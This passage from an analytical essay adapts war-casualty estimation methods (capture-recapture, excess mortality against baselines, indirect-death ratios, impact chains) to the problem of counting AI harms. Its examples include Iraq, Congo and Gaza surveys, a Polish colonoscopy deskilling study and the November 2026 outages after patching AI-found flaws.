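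The researcher would also have to remove duplicates and articles about a type of harm in general. In a search for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, *A pragmatic classification framework* found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor. Removing duplicates and general articles left three individual cases. The monitor also limits downloads to 100 results at a time, so assembling the list takes work.

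Matching incidents is harder than matching people, who have names and dates of birth. *Whose Risks Count?* matches records that share a news article or an incident number. Otherwise, it generally compares an OECD record with another tracker's only if their dates are within 45 days of each other. The OECD's monitor uses the date of the news report, while the AI Incident Database usually uses the date of the harm. If software wrongly cut off someone's benefits in March and a newspaper reported it in July, the two records could be too far apart to match.

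Delays are common. The median gap between the start of a harm and the date in the tracker's record was 117 days in cases where the researchers knew both. The researchers also treat uncertain matches as separate incidents, which would make a capture–recapture estimate too high. Anyone making such an estimate should calculate the total twice, once with only the certain matches and once with the uncertain ones included.

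Shared news sources would have the opposite effect. Richards and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both rely mainly on news and trade media. The AI Incident Database's largest sources in 2024 were The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times, according to *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024). The OECD says its supplier, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, so it is unlikely to miss a story that all three outlets cover. Adding the OECD's monitor as a third list would help much less than adding court files, because all three trackers draw on the same coverage.

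If a researcher fixed the definitions and the matching, the remaining bias would probably make the estimate too low. The result could then be a rough minimum, such as "probably at least 500 incidents". Without those corrections, errors in both directions might partly cancel out, and nobody could tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

Incidents with no chance of publicity are a more serious problem. *A pragmatic classification framework* describes six stages that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and the report must then reach the database and meet its definition of an incident. If half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, fewer than 2% would pass all six. The paper's example of an incident likely to fail involves a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises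 people from certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

If 1,000 incidents a year have some chance of reaching the news and 9,000 have none, even perfect use of the trackers would produce an estimate of 1,000. The confidence interval might still be narrow, because it reflects only chance variation in which incidents the trackers found and excludes the 9,000 they could never have found.

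The result would also be a number of incidents, whereas the Gaza study estimated a number of people. An estimate of 500 missing incidents could therefore mean 500 victims, or several hundred thousand if one incident resembled Robodebt.

### Lists that do not start with the news

A better estimate needs at least one list whose entries do not depend on press coverage. Companies' financial filings would add little, even though American law requires listed companies to disclose important risks. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents it studied. For 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents, no company involved filed reports with the American securities regulator. Companies' filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. A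 list made from these filings would be weakest on the diffuse and systemic harms that the trackers also tend to miss.

Court records are more promising, although many lawsuits make the news, and some begin because a victim read about someone else's case. A researcher could reduce the problem by searching court files directly instead of relying on cases someone had already noticed, but the search would still miss people who can't afford a lawyer.

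Complaints to regulators, consumer bodies and benefits tribunals would include some of the people whose harms no AI incident tracker recorded. Suppose a researcher reads a random sample of a tribunal's files, finds 100 cases in which software wrongly stopped someone's benefits, and can match only two of them to entries in a tracker. The tracker would then contain about 2% of such cases. If it had 30 cases from that tribunal, the estimated total would be 1,500. This estimate would be rough because it depends on two matches, and it would exclude anyone who never appealed, but it would be a better guide than the 30 cases alone.

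Privacy is the main practical obstacle to matching cases across two sources, because the researcher needs enough detail to recognise the same case in both. A public body could do the matching itself and publish only the number of shared cases. For example, the European Commission could compare the serious-incident reports it receives with the public databases without revealing which companies filed them.

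Injuries from driverless cars are probably the best place to try the method first. *A pragmatic classification framework* names vehicle crash filings among the few authoritative sources on AI harm. A researcher could compare one state's filings for a year with police records and the AI Incident Database. Matching would be fairly easy because each crash has a date and a place. The researcher could estimate minor and fatal crashes separately, since fatal ones are more likely to be on every list. If the official filings were nearly complete, the researcher would not need to estimate the total and could just count the crashes missing from the AI Incident Database.

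## Measuring indirect harm against a baseline

Capture–recapture reveals little about indirect deaths, because few of them appear on any list. To estimate them, epidemiologists start from excess mortality, the number of deaths above the baseline:

excess deaths = (observed death rate − baseline death rate) × population × time

If a province of two million people normally has 5 deaths per 1,000 people each year, and the rate rises to 6.5 in a year of war, the increase comes to 3,000 deaths. Nobody can say which of the year's 13,000 deaths these were. The figure is also net, so 200 fewer deaths in car crashes would offset 200 extra deaths from disease.

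If the normal rate was 6, the same year of war caused 1,000 excess deaths, not 3,000. An error of one death per 1,000 in the baseline would therefore triple the estimate. Researchers can try to observe the death rate during a war, but they can only infer what it would have been without the war.

Daponte (2007), in *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties*, likens a war to an unplanned experiment, in which researchers need either a comparison group, such as neighbouring countries, or a projection of what would have happened in peacetime. Both are hard to obtain. Iraq was under economic sanctions until two months after the American-led invasion of March 2003, so its pre-war death rate was that of a country already in trouble. Daponte suggests that statisticians may do best to estimate the death rate in each period and leave political scientists to debate how much of the rise to attribute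 to each policy.

### Three death tolls for Iraq

Where governments have stopped registering deaths reliably, researchers usually use household surveys. Interviewers ask each family who lived in the home before the war, who has died since, and when and how they died. The researchers then calculate death rates before and after the war began and apply them to the whole population.

*Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006), published in the *Lancet*, used this method. Interviewers, all doctors, visited 1,849 households in 47 clusters of neighbouring homes. The families reported 82 deaths in the 14 months or so before the invasion and 547 in the 40 months after it. The death rate had risen from 5.5 to 13.3 per 1,000 people a year, which implied 654,965 excess deaths by mid-2006, with a 95% confidence interval of 392,979 to 942,636. Burnham and colleagues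 attributed 601,027 of these deaths to violence. That estimate was based on 300 violent deaths in the sample, so each represented about 2,000 nationwide.

Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization then ran a much larger survey, the Iraq Family Health Survey. Alkhuzai, Ahmad and colleagues (2008), in *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006*, reported a quarter as many violent deaths for the same period:

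| Source | Method | Violent deaths, March 2003 to June 2006 | 95% range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Iraq Body Count | Press reports | 47,668 (civilians only) | – |
| Alkhuzai and colleagues | 9,345 households | 151,000 | 104,000–223,000 |
| Burnham and colleagues | 1,849 households | 601,027 | 426,369–793,663 |

The two surveys' ranges do not even overlap, so chance in the choice of households is an unlikely explanation.

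In *Reality checks*, Dardagan, Sloboda and Dougherty (2006) of Iraq Body Count argued that the *Lancet* figure was implausible. It implied that a thousand people a day had died violently in the first half of 2006, with officials and journalists noticing fewer than a tenth of the deaths, and that families held half a million death certificates that no authority had a record of issuing. On the first point, Burnham and colleagues could find no war except Bosnia in which counts based on reports and hospital records had captured more than 20% of the deaths that surveys found. Their interviewers had also asked for certificates for 545 of the deaths, and families produced 501.

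Interviewers for the larger survey could not safely reach 115 of its 1,086 clusters, most of them in the violent provinces of Anbar and Baghdad. Alkhuzai and colleagues estimated deaths in those clusters using Iraq Body Count's data on where people had died, then assumed that families had not reported about 35% of deaths. These two adjustments raised the rate of violent death from 0.80 to 1.67 per 1,000 people a year, so they account for more than half of the estimated 151,000 deaths.

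A later survey makes the *Lancet* figure look too high. For *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (2013), Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, including Burnham, visited 2,000 households in 100 clusters. They estimated 405,000 excess deaths by mid-2011, with a range of 48,000 to 751,000. An allowance for families who had left the country raised the estimate to about 461,000. Both estimates are lower than the 2006 study's, even though they cover five more years. The team suggested that their way of choosing households may have avoided a bias towards deaths in earlier surveys, but they also thought families might have forgotten or concealed some deaths.

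The dispute also damaged the standing of the lead researcher, Burnham. In February 2009 AAPOR, the American professional association for opinion researchers, announced that he had violated its code of ethics. According to Daily Research News Online's *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009), he had repeatedly refused to disclose facts about the research. His university stood by the results but barred him from leading research on human subjects for five years because it judged that the study had put participants at risk.

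### The same deaths, a different baseline

Most of the argument over Iraq concerned violent deaths, for which the baseline hardly matters, because Iraqis seldom died violently in the year before the invasion. For indirect deaths, the baseline matters a great deal. Both surveys found similar numbers of non-violent deaths after the invasion, but they disagreed about how many such deaths were normal:

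| | Burnham and colleagues | Alkhuzai and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-violent deaths per day after the invasion | 416 | 372 |
| Non-violent deaths per 1,000 people a year, before | 5.4 | 3.07 |
| Non-violent deaths per 1,000 people a year, after | 6.0 | 4.92 |
| Implied non-violent excess deaths | 54,000 | about 170,000 |

Alkhuzai and colleagues did not publish an excess figure. The 170,000 comes from putting their rates into the formula, with a population of about 27.6 million and a period of 40 months. Their survey found a quarter as many violent deaths as the other survey, but it implies about three times as many indirect deaths.

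Neither number is reliable. Alkhuzai and colleagues warned that families may have been less likely to report deaths from before 2003 than recent ones, which would make the baseline too low and the rise too large. The uncertainty range for Burnham and colleagues' estimate runs from a fall of 1.2 deaths per 1,000 to a rise of 3.0, or from roughly 100,000 fewer non-violent deaths than normal to 260,000 more. MIT's *The Human Cost of the War in Iraq*, the team's companion report, gives about 53,000 excess non-violent deaths and suggests that they reflect worse health and access to care. That explanation may be right, but the survey could not distinguish the increase from no increase.

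Daponte also doubted the 2006 study's baseline because the UN put Iraq's pre-war death rate at 10 per 1,000, nearly double the survey's 5.5. Burnham and colleagues had already supported their figure by citing American government sources that gave similar ones. Subtracting the UN's 10 from the survey's wartime rate of 13.3 would not settle the matter. If families had forgotten almost half of the deaths before the war, they had probably forgotten some of the later ones too, and the 13.3 would also be too low. A baseline from one source and a wartime rate from another can differ because of how each was measured, even when the true death rate has not changed.

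### 5.4 million deaths in Congo

In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where hunger and disease caused most of the deaths, the choice of baseline could change the estimated death toll by millions. The International Rescue Committee's *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo* used five surveys to estimate 5.4 million excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007. About 2.1 million of these deaths occurred after the war formally ended in 2002.

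The Human Security Report, from a research group at a Canadian university, argued that estimates of Congo's death toll were "at least twice as high as they should be", as quoted in the Taipei Times (2010). According to African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010), one of the group's objections was that the first two surveys had not used representative samples, and the group compared their child death rates with those from a separate national health survey.

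The critics' other objection was to the baseline. The International Rescue Committee had assumed that without the war, 1.5 people in every 1,000 would have died each month, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The critics preferred 2.0, the rate in western Congo in 2000. In a region of ten million people where surveyors find a rate of 2.2, the lower baseline gives 84,000 excess deaths a year and the higher one 24,000.

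Congo Research Group (2010) sided with the International Rescue Committee on the baseline. The death rate was 1.3 in Congo's 1984 census and 1.2 in a UNICEF figure for 1996, so the committee's baseline was already higher than the country's history suggested. The critics' choice of western Congo as a comparison group has some logic because the region saw less of the fighting, but it was still part of a country at war. If the war had also cut off trade and medicine there, using its death rate as the baseline would count some of the war's victims as normal deaths.

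The problem gets worse over time. A rate from just before a war is a reasonable guide to what the next six months would have been like without the war, but a much weaker guide to the ninth year. By then, Congo's economy, birth rate and health care might have changed a good deal even in peace.

### Violent and non-violent deaths in Gaza

The household survey by Spagat and colleagues, which found that Gaza's health ministry had undercounted violent deaths, recorded violent and nonviolent deaths separately. Interviewers first listed everyone who had lived in each household on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began. They then asked what had happened to each person and, if the person had died, whether the death was violent. Listing the household first makes it harder for a family to add a cousin who lived elsewhere and whose own relatives might report the same death.

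The survey covered 9,729 people and the period up to 5 January 2025. Spagat and colleagues estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a range of 63,600 to 86,800, and 16,300 non-violent deaths. To estimate how many of the non-violent deaths were due to the war, they used US Census Bureau projections to calculate that 7,716 people would have died in those 15 months anyway. Subtracting these expected deaths left 8,540 excess non-violent deaths, with a range of 4,540 to 12,500.

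This design limits the error that a wrong baseline can cause. If the true baseline were a quarter higher, the estimate of excess non-violent deaths would fall to about 6,600, while the estimate of violent deaths would stay at 75,200. But the published range for non-violent deaths does not include uncertainty in the baseline, and it is based on only 64 deaths in the sample.

The estimate of indirect deaths is probably too low. Interviewers could not enter northern Gaza or Rafah, so they relied on people who had fled, and aid had the most trouble reaching those who stayed in the north. They also could not interview households in which everyone had died. The survey took place months before a UN-backed food-security panel declared a famine in Gaza City in August 2025, and Spagat and colleagues expect the ratio of non-violent to violent deaths to have risen since the survey.

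A population-wide total can also hide a catastrophe in a small group. Another study found that about 40% of Gaza's dialysis patients had died or left the territory. Spagat and colleagues note that if there were 1,000 to 2,000 such patients and 40% died, that would add only 400 to 800 deaths to the total. Someone who saw only the figure of 8,540 could not tell that dialysis patients had lost the treatment that kept them alive.

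### Four indirect deaths for every direct one

Surveys are slow and dangerous, so an alternative is to estimate indirect deaths by multiplying direct deaths by a standard ratio, usually four to one. *Beyond the Battlefield* (Alda and Mc Evoy, 2017) traces this ratio to a 2008 report by the Geneva Declaration Secretariat, an office that tracked armed violence. The report found between 3 and 15 indirect deaths per direct death in the conflicts since the early 1990s that had good data, and proposed four as a cautious worldwide average.

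In July 2024, Rasha Khatib, Martin McKee and Salim Yusuf applied this ratio to Gaza in a letter to the *Lancet*. They added four indirect deaths for each of the 37,396 deaths reported by then, and wrote that a total of up to 186,000 or more was not implausible. Many readers took this as an estimate of how many people had already died, but the total also included deaths in the months and years to come.

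Spagat and colleagues found about one indirect death for every nine direct ones up to January 2025, a result they call incompatible with a ratio of four or more indirect deaths per direct death. With their estimate of 75,200 violent deaths, a ratio of four would imply some 300,000 indirect deaths, 35 times what the survey found. The survey cannot refute a forecast about later years, but it shows that the ratio was badly wrong for the war's first 15 months.

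Other wars differ just as much:

| War | Indirect deaths per direct death |
|---|---:|
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0.02 |
| Gaza, October 2023 to January 2025 | 0.11 |
| Yemen, 2015–19 | 0.5 |
| Darfur, September 2003 to December 2008 | 2.4–3.8 |

The figures for Kosovo and Yemen come from studies that Spagat and colleagues cite, and those for Darfur, in western Sudan, come from a study that Alda and Mc Evoy describe. They are not strictly comparable. The Kosovo figure comes from *The Kosovo Memory Book*, which lists individual victims and classes 281 of 13,517 as indirect. Such a list will miss indirect deaths that nobody connected with the war, but no plausible correction would bring Kosovo's figure close to Darfur's.

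The ratio of indirect to violent deaths also changes during a war. In Darfur's first months, almost three people died violently for each indirect death. Between April and December 2004 there were four or five indirect deaths for each violent one, and from mid-2006 there were ten or more. This is partly because the ratio rises when violent deaths fall, even if disease is killing no more people than before. Indirect deaths in Darfur seemed to depend on how many people had recently fled their homes and how much aid reached them, not on how many had been shot.

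A multiplier for AI incidents would have all these problems and some new ones. Direct war deaths are a count of people, but the AI Incident Database's roughly 1,800 records range from a single fraud to Robodebt. The number of records also depends on where editors look. A multiplier of four would have added four indirect harms for each manipulated video Atherton found by searching Kosovo's old press coverage, even though the search itself caused no harm.

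Worse, some indirect harms occur where there is no direct harm to multiply. Many people in a town might stop applying for benefits because they have read about Robodebt, even if nobody there received a wrongful debt. Multiplying the town's direct harm by four would then give an estimate of zero indirect harm. A ratio could be defensible within narrow limits. If researchers had measured both direct and indirect harm from the same dispatch software in ten cities, they might use the range of ratios to make a rough guess about an eleventh. But no one has done enough of this measurement to support a general ratio for AI.

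### A hundred deaths among ten thousand

AI's indirect harm can in principle be measured against a baseline, but it is likely to be much smaller relative to that baseline than the harm from a war. In Gaza, the survey's estimate of deaths from all causes was about 12 times the number expected in peacetime, so the increase would have been clear even with a poor baseline.

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot, and that 10 in every 100,000 of them would normally die each year from a particular cause, such as suicide. That makes 10,000 expected deaths a year. If the chatbot raises the risk by 1%, another 100 people die each year. A plane crash that killed 100 people would make news around the world, but these deaths would be very hard to see in the statistics.

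The number of deaths varies from year to year even when the risk stays the same. For rare events that happen independently, the standard deviation is about the square root of the expected number. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so chance alone typically moves the total by about as much as the chatbot does. Without the chatbot, the total would fall between 9,800 and 10,200 in about 95% of years. The chatbot raises the expected total to 10,100, which is well inside that range.

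A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. By the usual standard, a researcher with one year of data would detect this 1% increase only about one time in six. For an 80% chance, which researchers commonly aim for, the chatbot would have to increase deaths by about 2.8%, or the researcher would need nearly eight years of data. These figures assume the researcher knows the baseline exactly. If they had to estimate it from an equally large group of people who did not use the chatbot, chance would affect both groups, and they would need almost 16 years of data.

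An effect can be easier to detect in a smaller group, as the dialysis patients in Gaza suggest. Suppose all 100 extra deaths occur among one million users who were already at high risk, of whom 1,000 would normally die each year. Deaths in that group would rise by 10%, while chance would typically change the yearly total by only about 32. A researcher would then have a good chance of seeing the effect within a year. But the researcher would have to know in advance which users were at high risk, and perhaps only the company that runs the chatbot could identify them.

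More data cannot correct a wrong baseline. If deaths from this cause had been rising by 2% a year before the chatbot appeared, one analyst might expect the rise to continue and another might expect deaths to level off. After five years, their baselines would differ by more than 1,000 deaths a year, ten times the effect they were looking for.

### When everyone is exposed

A war usually has a starting date, so the death rate before it can serve as a baseline. AI has no such date because its use tends to spread gradually. A few people try a chatbot, then their colleagues do, and a year later it is built into most new phones. The economy, medicine and other technologies also change over the same years, which makes AI's effect on the death rate harder to isolate.

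Comparing users with non-users raises a different problem, because the two groups may differ to begin with. Researchers can adjust for age, which official records include, but adjusting for loneliness is much harder because hardly anyone records it.

For some harms, there may be no unexposed group. Someone who has never used AI can still lose a job offer because an employer's software rejected them, or stop trusting genuine videos because other people share fakes. If researchers used such people as the comparison group, the baseline could already include some of the harm, as it may have in western Congo.

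### Ways to find a comparison

A *staggered roll-out* supplies a comparison group for a while. Imagine that a welfare agency introduces new software in half of its offices in January and in the rest in July. By June, wrongful refusals in the first group have risen from 200 a month to 290. In the offices still waiting, they have risen from 180 to 210, perhaps because more people are applying. Researchers can subtract the second rise from the first:

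(290 − 200) − (210 − 180) = 60 extra refusals a month

Economists call this a *difference-in-differences*. It works if refusals in both groups would have risen by the same amount without the software. That assumption fails if the agency starts with its busiest offices, where problems were already growing faster. Researchers can partly check the assumption by comparing the two groups' trends before January and looking for a similar jump in the second group after July. The result would be far more convincing if the agency drew lots to decide which offices went first, which would cost almost nothing.

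An *outage* does the reverse and briefly removes a technology that everyone uses. If a chatbot fails for six hours, researchers can compare those hours with the same hours in other weeks. But this works only for harms that are common and quick. At 10,000 deaths a year, about seven would occur in any six hours, far too few to show a 1% change. Calls to a crisis line or complaints about fake images might be frequent enough. Some users will switch to a rival chatbot, which hides part of the effect, and losing the service may itself upset people. An outage also cannot reverse harm that took years to build up, such as a lost skill.

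In a *randomised trial*, researchers randomly assign who gets the technology, so the groups should differ only by chance in age, loneliness and everything else. Trials are the best protection against a false baseline, but they must be enormous to detect rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in a cause of death that kills 10 in 100,000 people a year, researchers would need about 16 million people in each group for a year. They also could not ethically give people a product they expected to kill some of them. Trials are therefore more useful for more common outcomes that may come before serious harm, such as poor sleep, missed diagnoses or wrongly refused claims.

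### Missed growths in Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the introduction of an AI system to look for this kind of indirect harm. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen. The study tested whether doctors who got used to this help became worse at finding adenomas without it.

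Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether a patient's doctor used it. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

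The calculation is the same as for excess deaths. At the old rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients. They found them in 145, a shortfall of 39. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, corresponds to about 10 to 68 patients. Nobody can say which patients had adenomas that were missed, and most missed adenomas would never have become cancer. No AI system had examined the 648 patients, so an incident database editor would have had no event to record. But if the researchers are right, the software harmed some of these patients by weakening their doctors' skills.

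The study could detect this with fewer than 1,500 patients because adenomas are common. Its baseline is weak, however, because more than the software may have changed between the two periods. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before it was introduced. That would be odd if lost skill were the only change, since the software is supposed to catch what doctors miss. If two of the four centres had introduced the software three months later, the researchers could have checked whether detection also fell there without it.

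## Tracing knock-on effects through a chain of indicators

A comparison with a baseline, like the one in the Polish clinics, can show that harm rose after an event without showing how the event caused it. Measuring the steps between cause and harm helps narrow the explanations. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has developed a way to do this for explosive weapons in towns and cities, where one shell can wreck a pumping station and leave people miles away without clean water.

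### From a broken pump to a dry tap

In *Second Menu of Indicators to Measure the Reverberating Effects on Civilians*, Malaret Baldo and Batault divide the consequences of an explosion into three levels, which they call an *impact chain*. First, the explosion damages or destroys something. Next, a service such as water or schooling gets worse because of the damage. Finally, people's lives get worse because they have lost the service. The damage is a direct effect, and everything after it is a reverberating effect.

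Suppose shells hit a town of 100,000 people that has 25,000 homes and 20 drinking-water facilities, such as wells, pumps and treatment plants. A researcher could use one of UNIDIR's water indicators at each level:

| Level | Indicator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Damage | Share of drinking-water facilities damaged or destroyed | 5 ÷ 20 | 25% |
| Services | Share of homes that regularly receive safe drinking water | 15,000 ÷ 25,000 | 60%, down from 90% |
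| People | Share of the population using safe drinking-water services | 70,000 ÷ 100,000 | 70%, down from 90% |

The three results can change by different amounts. Here the shells damaged a quarter of the facilities, but a third of the homes that used to have safe water lost it, perhaps because one of the five damaged facilities was the main treatment plant. The share of people with safe water fell less than the share of homes because some families moved in with relatives whose taps still worked. In a town with spare pumps, the same damage might not have interrupted the supply. Malaret Baldo and Batault therefore want researchers to record how many homes and businesses a service reaches, as well as how many plants are not working.

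The last indicator still measures the use of a service. To find out whether the shelling made people ill, the researcher would need figures on disease, but disease has more possible causes. Diarrhoea, for example, could come from a crowded shelter as well as from dirty water. Malaret Baldo and Batault left out some indicators, including diet-related diseases, because the path from the explosion to the illness was too hard to trace.

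Indicators are also difficult to add up. UNIDIR's menu covers water and sanitation, food, the environment and the economy. Damage to energy infrastructure appears under all four because each depends on power, so a researcher who added the four lists together would count the same damaged power station four times.

### Rings of distance and windows of time

The effects of an explosion have no natural edge, so a researcher has to choose where and when to stop measuring. Malaret Baldo and Batault suggest taking the same measurements in ever larger rings, with a radius of 10 metres, then 100 metres, then a kilometre and so on. They suggest repeating the measurements after a week, a month and a year. For the shelled town, the share of homes without safe water might look like this:

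| Distance from the explosion | After a week | After a month | After a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 100 m | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| 100 m to 1 km | 40% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 km to 10 km | 5% | 30% | 5% |

The problem looks local after a week, but by the end of the month the treatment plant has run out of chlorine and much of the surrounding district has lost safe water too. The outer ring covers 99 times the area of the two inner rings combined, so a researcher who looked only within one kilometre could miss most of the people affected.

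Some of these homes might have lost safe water anyway, for example in a drought. For researchers who want a more thorough test, Malaret Baldo and Batault recommend a difference-in-differences comparison. If the share of homes with safe water also fell, from 90% to 85%, in a similar town that nobody shelled, the shelling probably explains 25 points of the shelled town's 30-point fall.

They also suggest grading how closely each indicator follows from the explosion. The top grade, *demonstrable causality*, requires a clear sequence in which the weapon was the only cause. *Reasonable association* means that a link is plausible but other causes may have contributed. The lowest grade is for presumed links that merit more research because the evidence is unclear. The top grade would be too strict for most AI harms, since an AI system is seldom the only cause.

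### Starting from the bomb or from the people

In early 2024, UNIDIR and the Explosive Weapons Monitor, a civil-society research project, invited more than 50 specialists and officials to Geneva to discuss how to collect this kind of data. *Understanding Civilian Harm from the Indirect or Reverberating Effects*, by Morais Figueiredo and Young, describes two main approaches.

*Incident-based* collection ties each piece of data to a particular attack, with its date, place, weapon and casualties. It helps researchers work out how an attack led to harm nearby, but it can easily miss harm that appears elsewhere or later. If a bomb destroys a hospital, the hospital's patients may overwhelm hospitals in neighbouring towns, where nobody has recorded an attack. Researchers also need to know who lived in the area and what services they had before the attack, and that information is often missing.

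*Impact-based* collection looks at how people's lives have changed, mostly through interviews, surveys and field visits. For a 2017 study in eastern Ukraine, researchers interviewed 55 people about the effects of explosive weapons on health care. This approach can pick up effects that nobody thought to look for. Workshop participants heard that damage to maternity hospitals had led to more caesarean sections in some places, while in others women had turned to traditional care or gone abroad to give birth. But fighting can keep researchers away from the people they need to interview, and some effects appear only after the war. It is also hard to tell whether explosive weapons or something else in the war caused a change.

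Many of the participants combine the approaches, and casualty records can help connect them. A recorder who notes victims' occupations may find that several nurses from one district have died, which gives researchers a reason to check whether the district's clinics are still treating patients.

The AI Incident Database is incident-based, while employment statistics are closer to the impact-based approach. AI trackers rarely connect the two kinds of evidence, but a series of computer failures in November 2026 shows why connecting them might be useful.

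### AI finds a flaw and a network goes down

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for flaws that AI had helped to find. The Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments took sites offline, according to Reuters' *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026). Popular AI's newsletter article *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that the shutdowns were a precaution and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the whole response was an overreaction. Whether or not the shutdowns were necessary, people who needed those sites that day lost a service.

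When AI finds a flaw, organisations may hurry to install the fix (a *patch*), which may interrupt a service and leave people unable to do something they need to do. UNIDIR's first level needs some adapting, because finding a flaw damages nothing. The nearest equivalent to damage is a system that stops working after somebody patches it.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency patches 200 servers in a hurry and six fail to restart, a failure rate of 3%. Its website is down for ten hours, during which 20,000 people would normally have used it. That week 500 people receive their money late, compared with 100 in a normal week, so the outage may have delayed about 400 payments. An incident record might list only the ten-hour outage and omit the late payments.

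A researcher could draw rings by dependence instead of distance in metres, which means little here. The agency would be in the middle, the people and companies that use its website in the next ring, and those who rely on these users in the outer ring, such as the landlords of people who received their benefits late.

#### The NSA's network

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a series of failures at large American organisations in November. In one that fits the chain, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost the use of an internal network for classified messages on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected.

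The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which does not contradict Clayton, since patching is a kind of maintenance. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who gave the same explanation as Clayton. Matishak's (2026) *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* cites another source who did, but says it remained unknown whether AI or a person had found the vulnerability.

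The link between the patch and the outage is therefore stronger than the link between AI and the patch. Each uncertain link makes the whole chain less certain. If a researcher were 80% sure that AI had found the flaw and, given that, 80% sure that patching it had caused the outage, they should be only 64% sure of both (0.8 × 0.8). A third link at 80% would lower that to 51%.

The effects on people seem to have been modest. The NSA staggered its employees' arrival times and closed its headquarters to most of them by the evening, and the building's cafeteria and Starbucks stayed shut the next day. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption but cites sources who said intelligence operations did not suffer. A big disruption at the second level of a chain can lead to little harm at the third.

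#### The other outages

None of the other large outages that month has a shown link to patching flaws that AI had found:

| Organisation | Began | Stated cause | Link to patching AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 or 12 November | A defect in a network fix that it started to install over the summer | None shown |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A new router that overwhelmed its network | None shown |
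| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug | None shown |
| Apple | 17 November | A faulty internal update | None shown |
| NSA | 17 November | Patching, according to Clayton | Probable for the patch, less certain for AI |

The FAA's failure probably did the most visible damage. It halted flights across the country for more than four hours, and Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, puts the number of cancelled flights at nearly 20,000. If a researcher counted all five outages as indirect harm from AI, most of the total harm might be due to the FAA's router.

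"None shown" is a weaker claim than "none" because evidence may still emerge. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI, but it did not tell the Associated Press what the summer's network fix was for. If the fix addressed a vulnerability that AI had found, the outage would belong in the chain.

### A bad week in an ordinary month

Senator Mark Warner has blamed the outages on organisations racing to patch flaws that AI finds faster than companies can fix them. Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages, received 6.4 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 17 November, four times as many as in a typical week (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*).

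Microsoft's outage accounts for nearly 3.9 million of those reports, so the total is weaker evidence of a change than it seems. The remaining 2.5 million are about one and a half times a typical week's total. Downdetector also counts large outages, those with more than 50,000 American reports about one company in a day. There were four that week, compared with an average of slightly more than one. But the number over 30 days was normal because October had been quiet. Outages have also become rarer since about 2022.

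November therefore looks alarming or ordinary depending on the window chosen. Mark Giles, whose company owns Downdetector, thought the cluster was mostly coincidence. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, points to decades of underinvestment in old systems. Downdetector's figures can't show which explanation is right, because users who complain that their email is down rarely know why. They also would not rule out a small rise in outages due to patching, since a longer decline in other failures could hide it.

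A better test would compare organisations that use PHP with similar ones that don't, before and after 21 October. If outages rose only among the PHP users, Warner's explanation would look much stronger. Researchers could also compare organisations that patched within a day with those that took two weeks, though the fastest may have had better engineers and so fewer failures regardless of when they patched.

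Timing alone would be a poor guide to which patch caused the outage. On 17 November, the day the NSA's network failed, American authorities also urged organisations to install a fix for Java, another widely used programming language. A security start-up had used AI to help find that flaw as well. Without Clayton's statement, a researcher might easily have linked the outage to the wrong patch. Researchers could also use the Java fix to collect data as events happen, by recording which organisations install it, when, and what fails afterwards.

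### Did AI cause 208,000 layoffs?

Job losses are harder to trace because AI's effects on employment are spread over years and thousands of employers. A chain of indicators might start with companies adopting AI, continue with changes in hiring and layoffs, and end with effects on workers' lives.

The Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. The figure is incident-based because each layoff comes from an announcement in which a company named AI as the reason.

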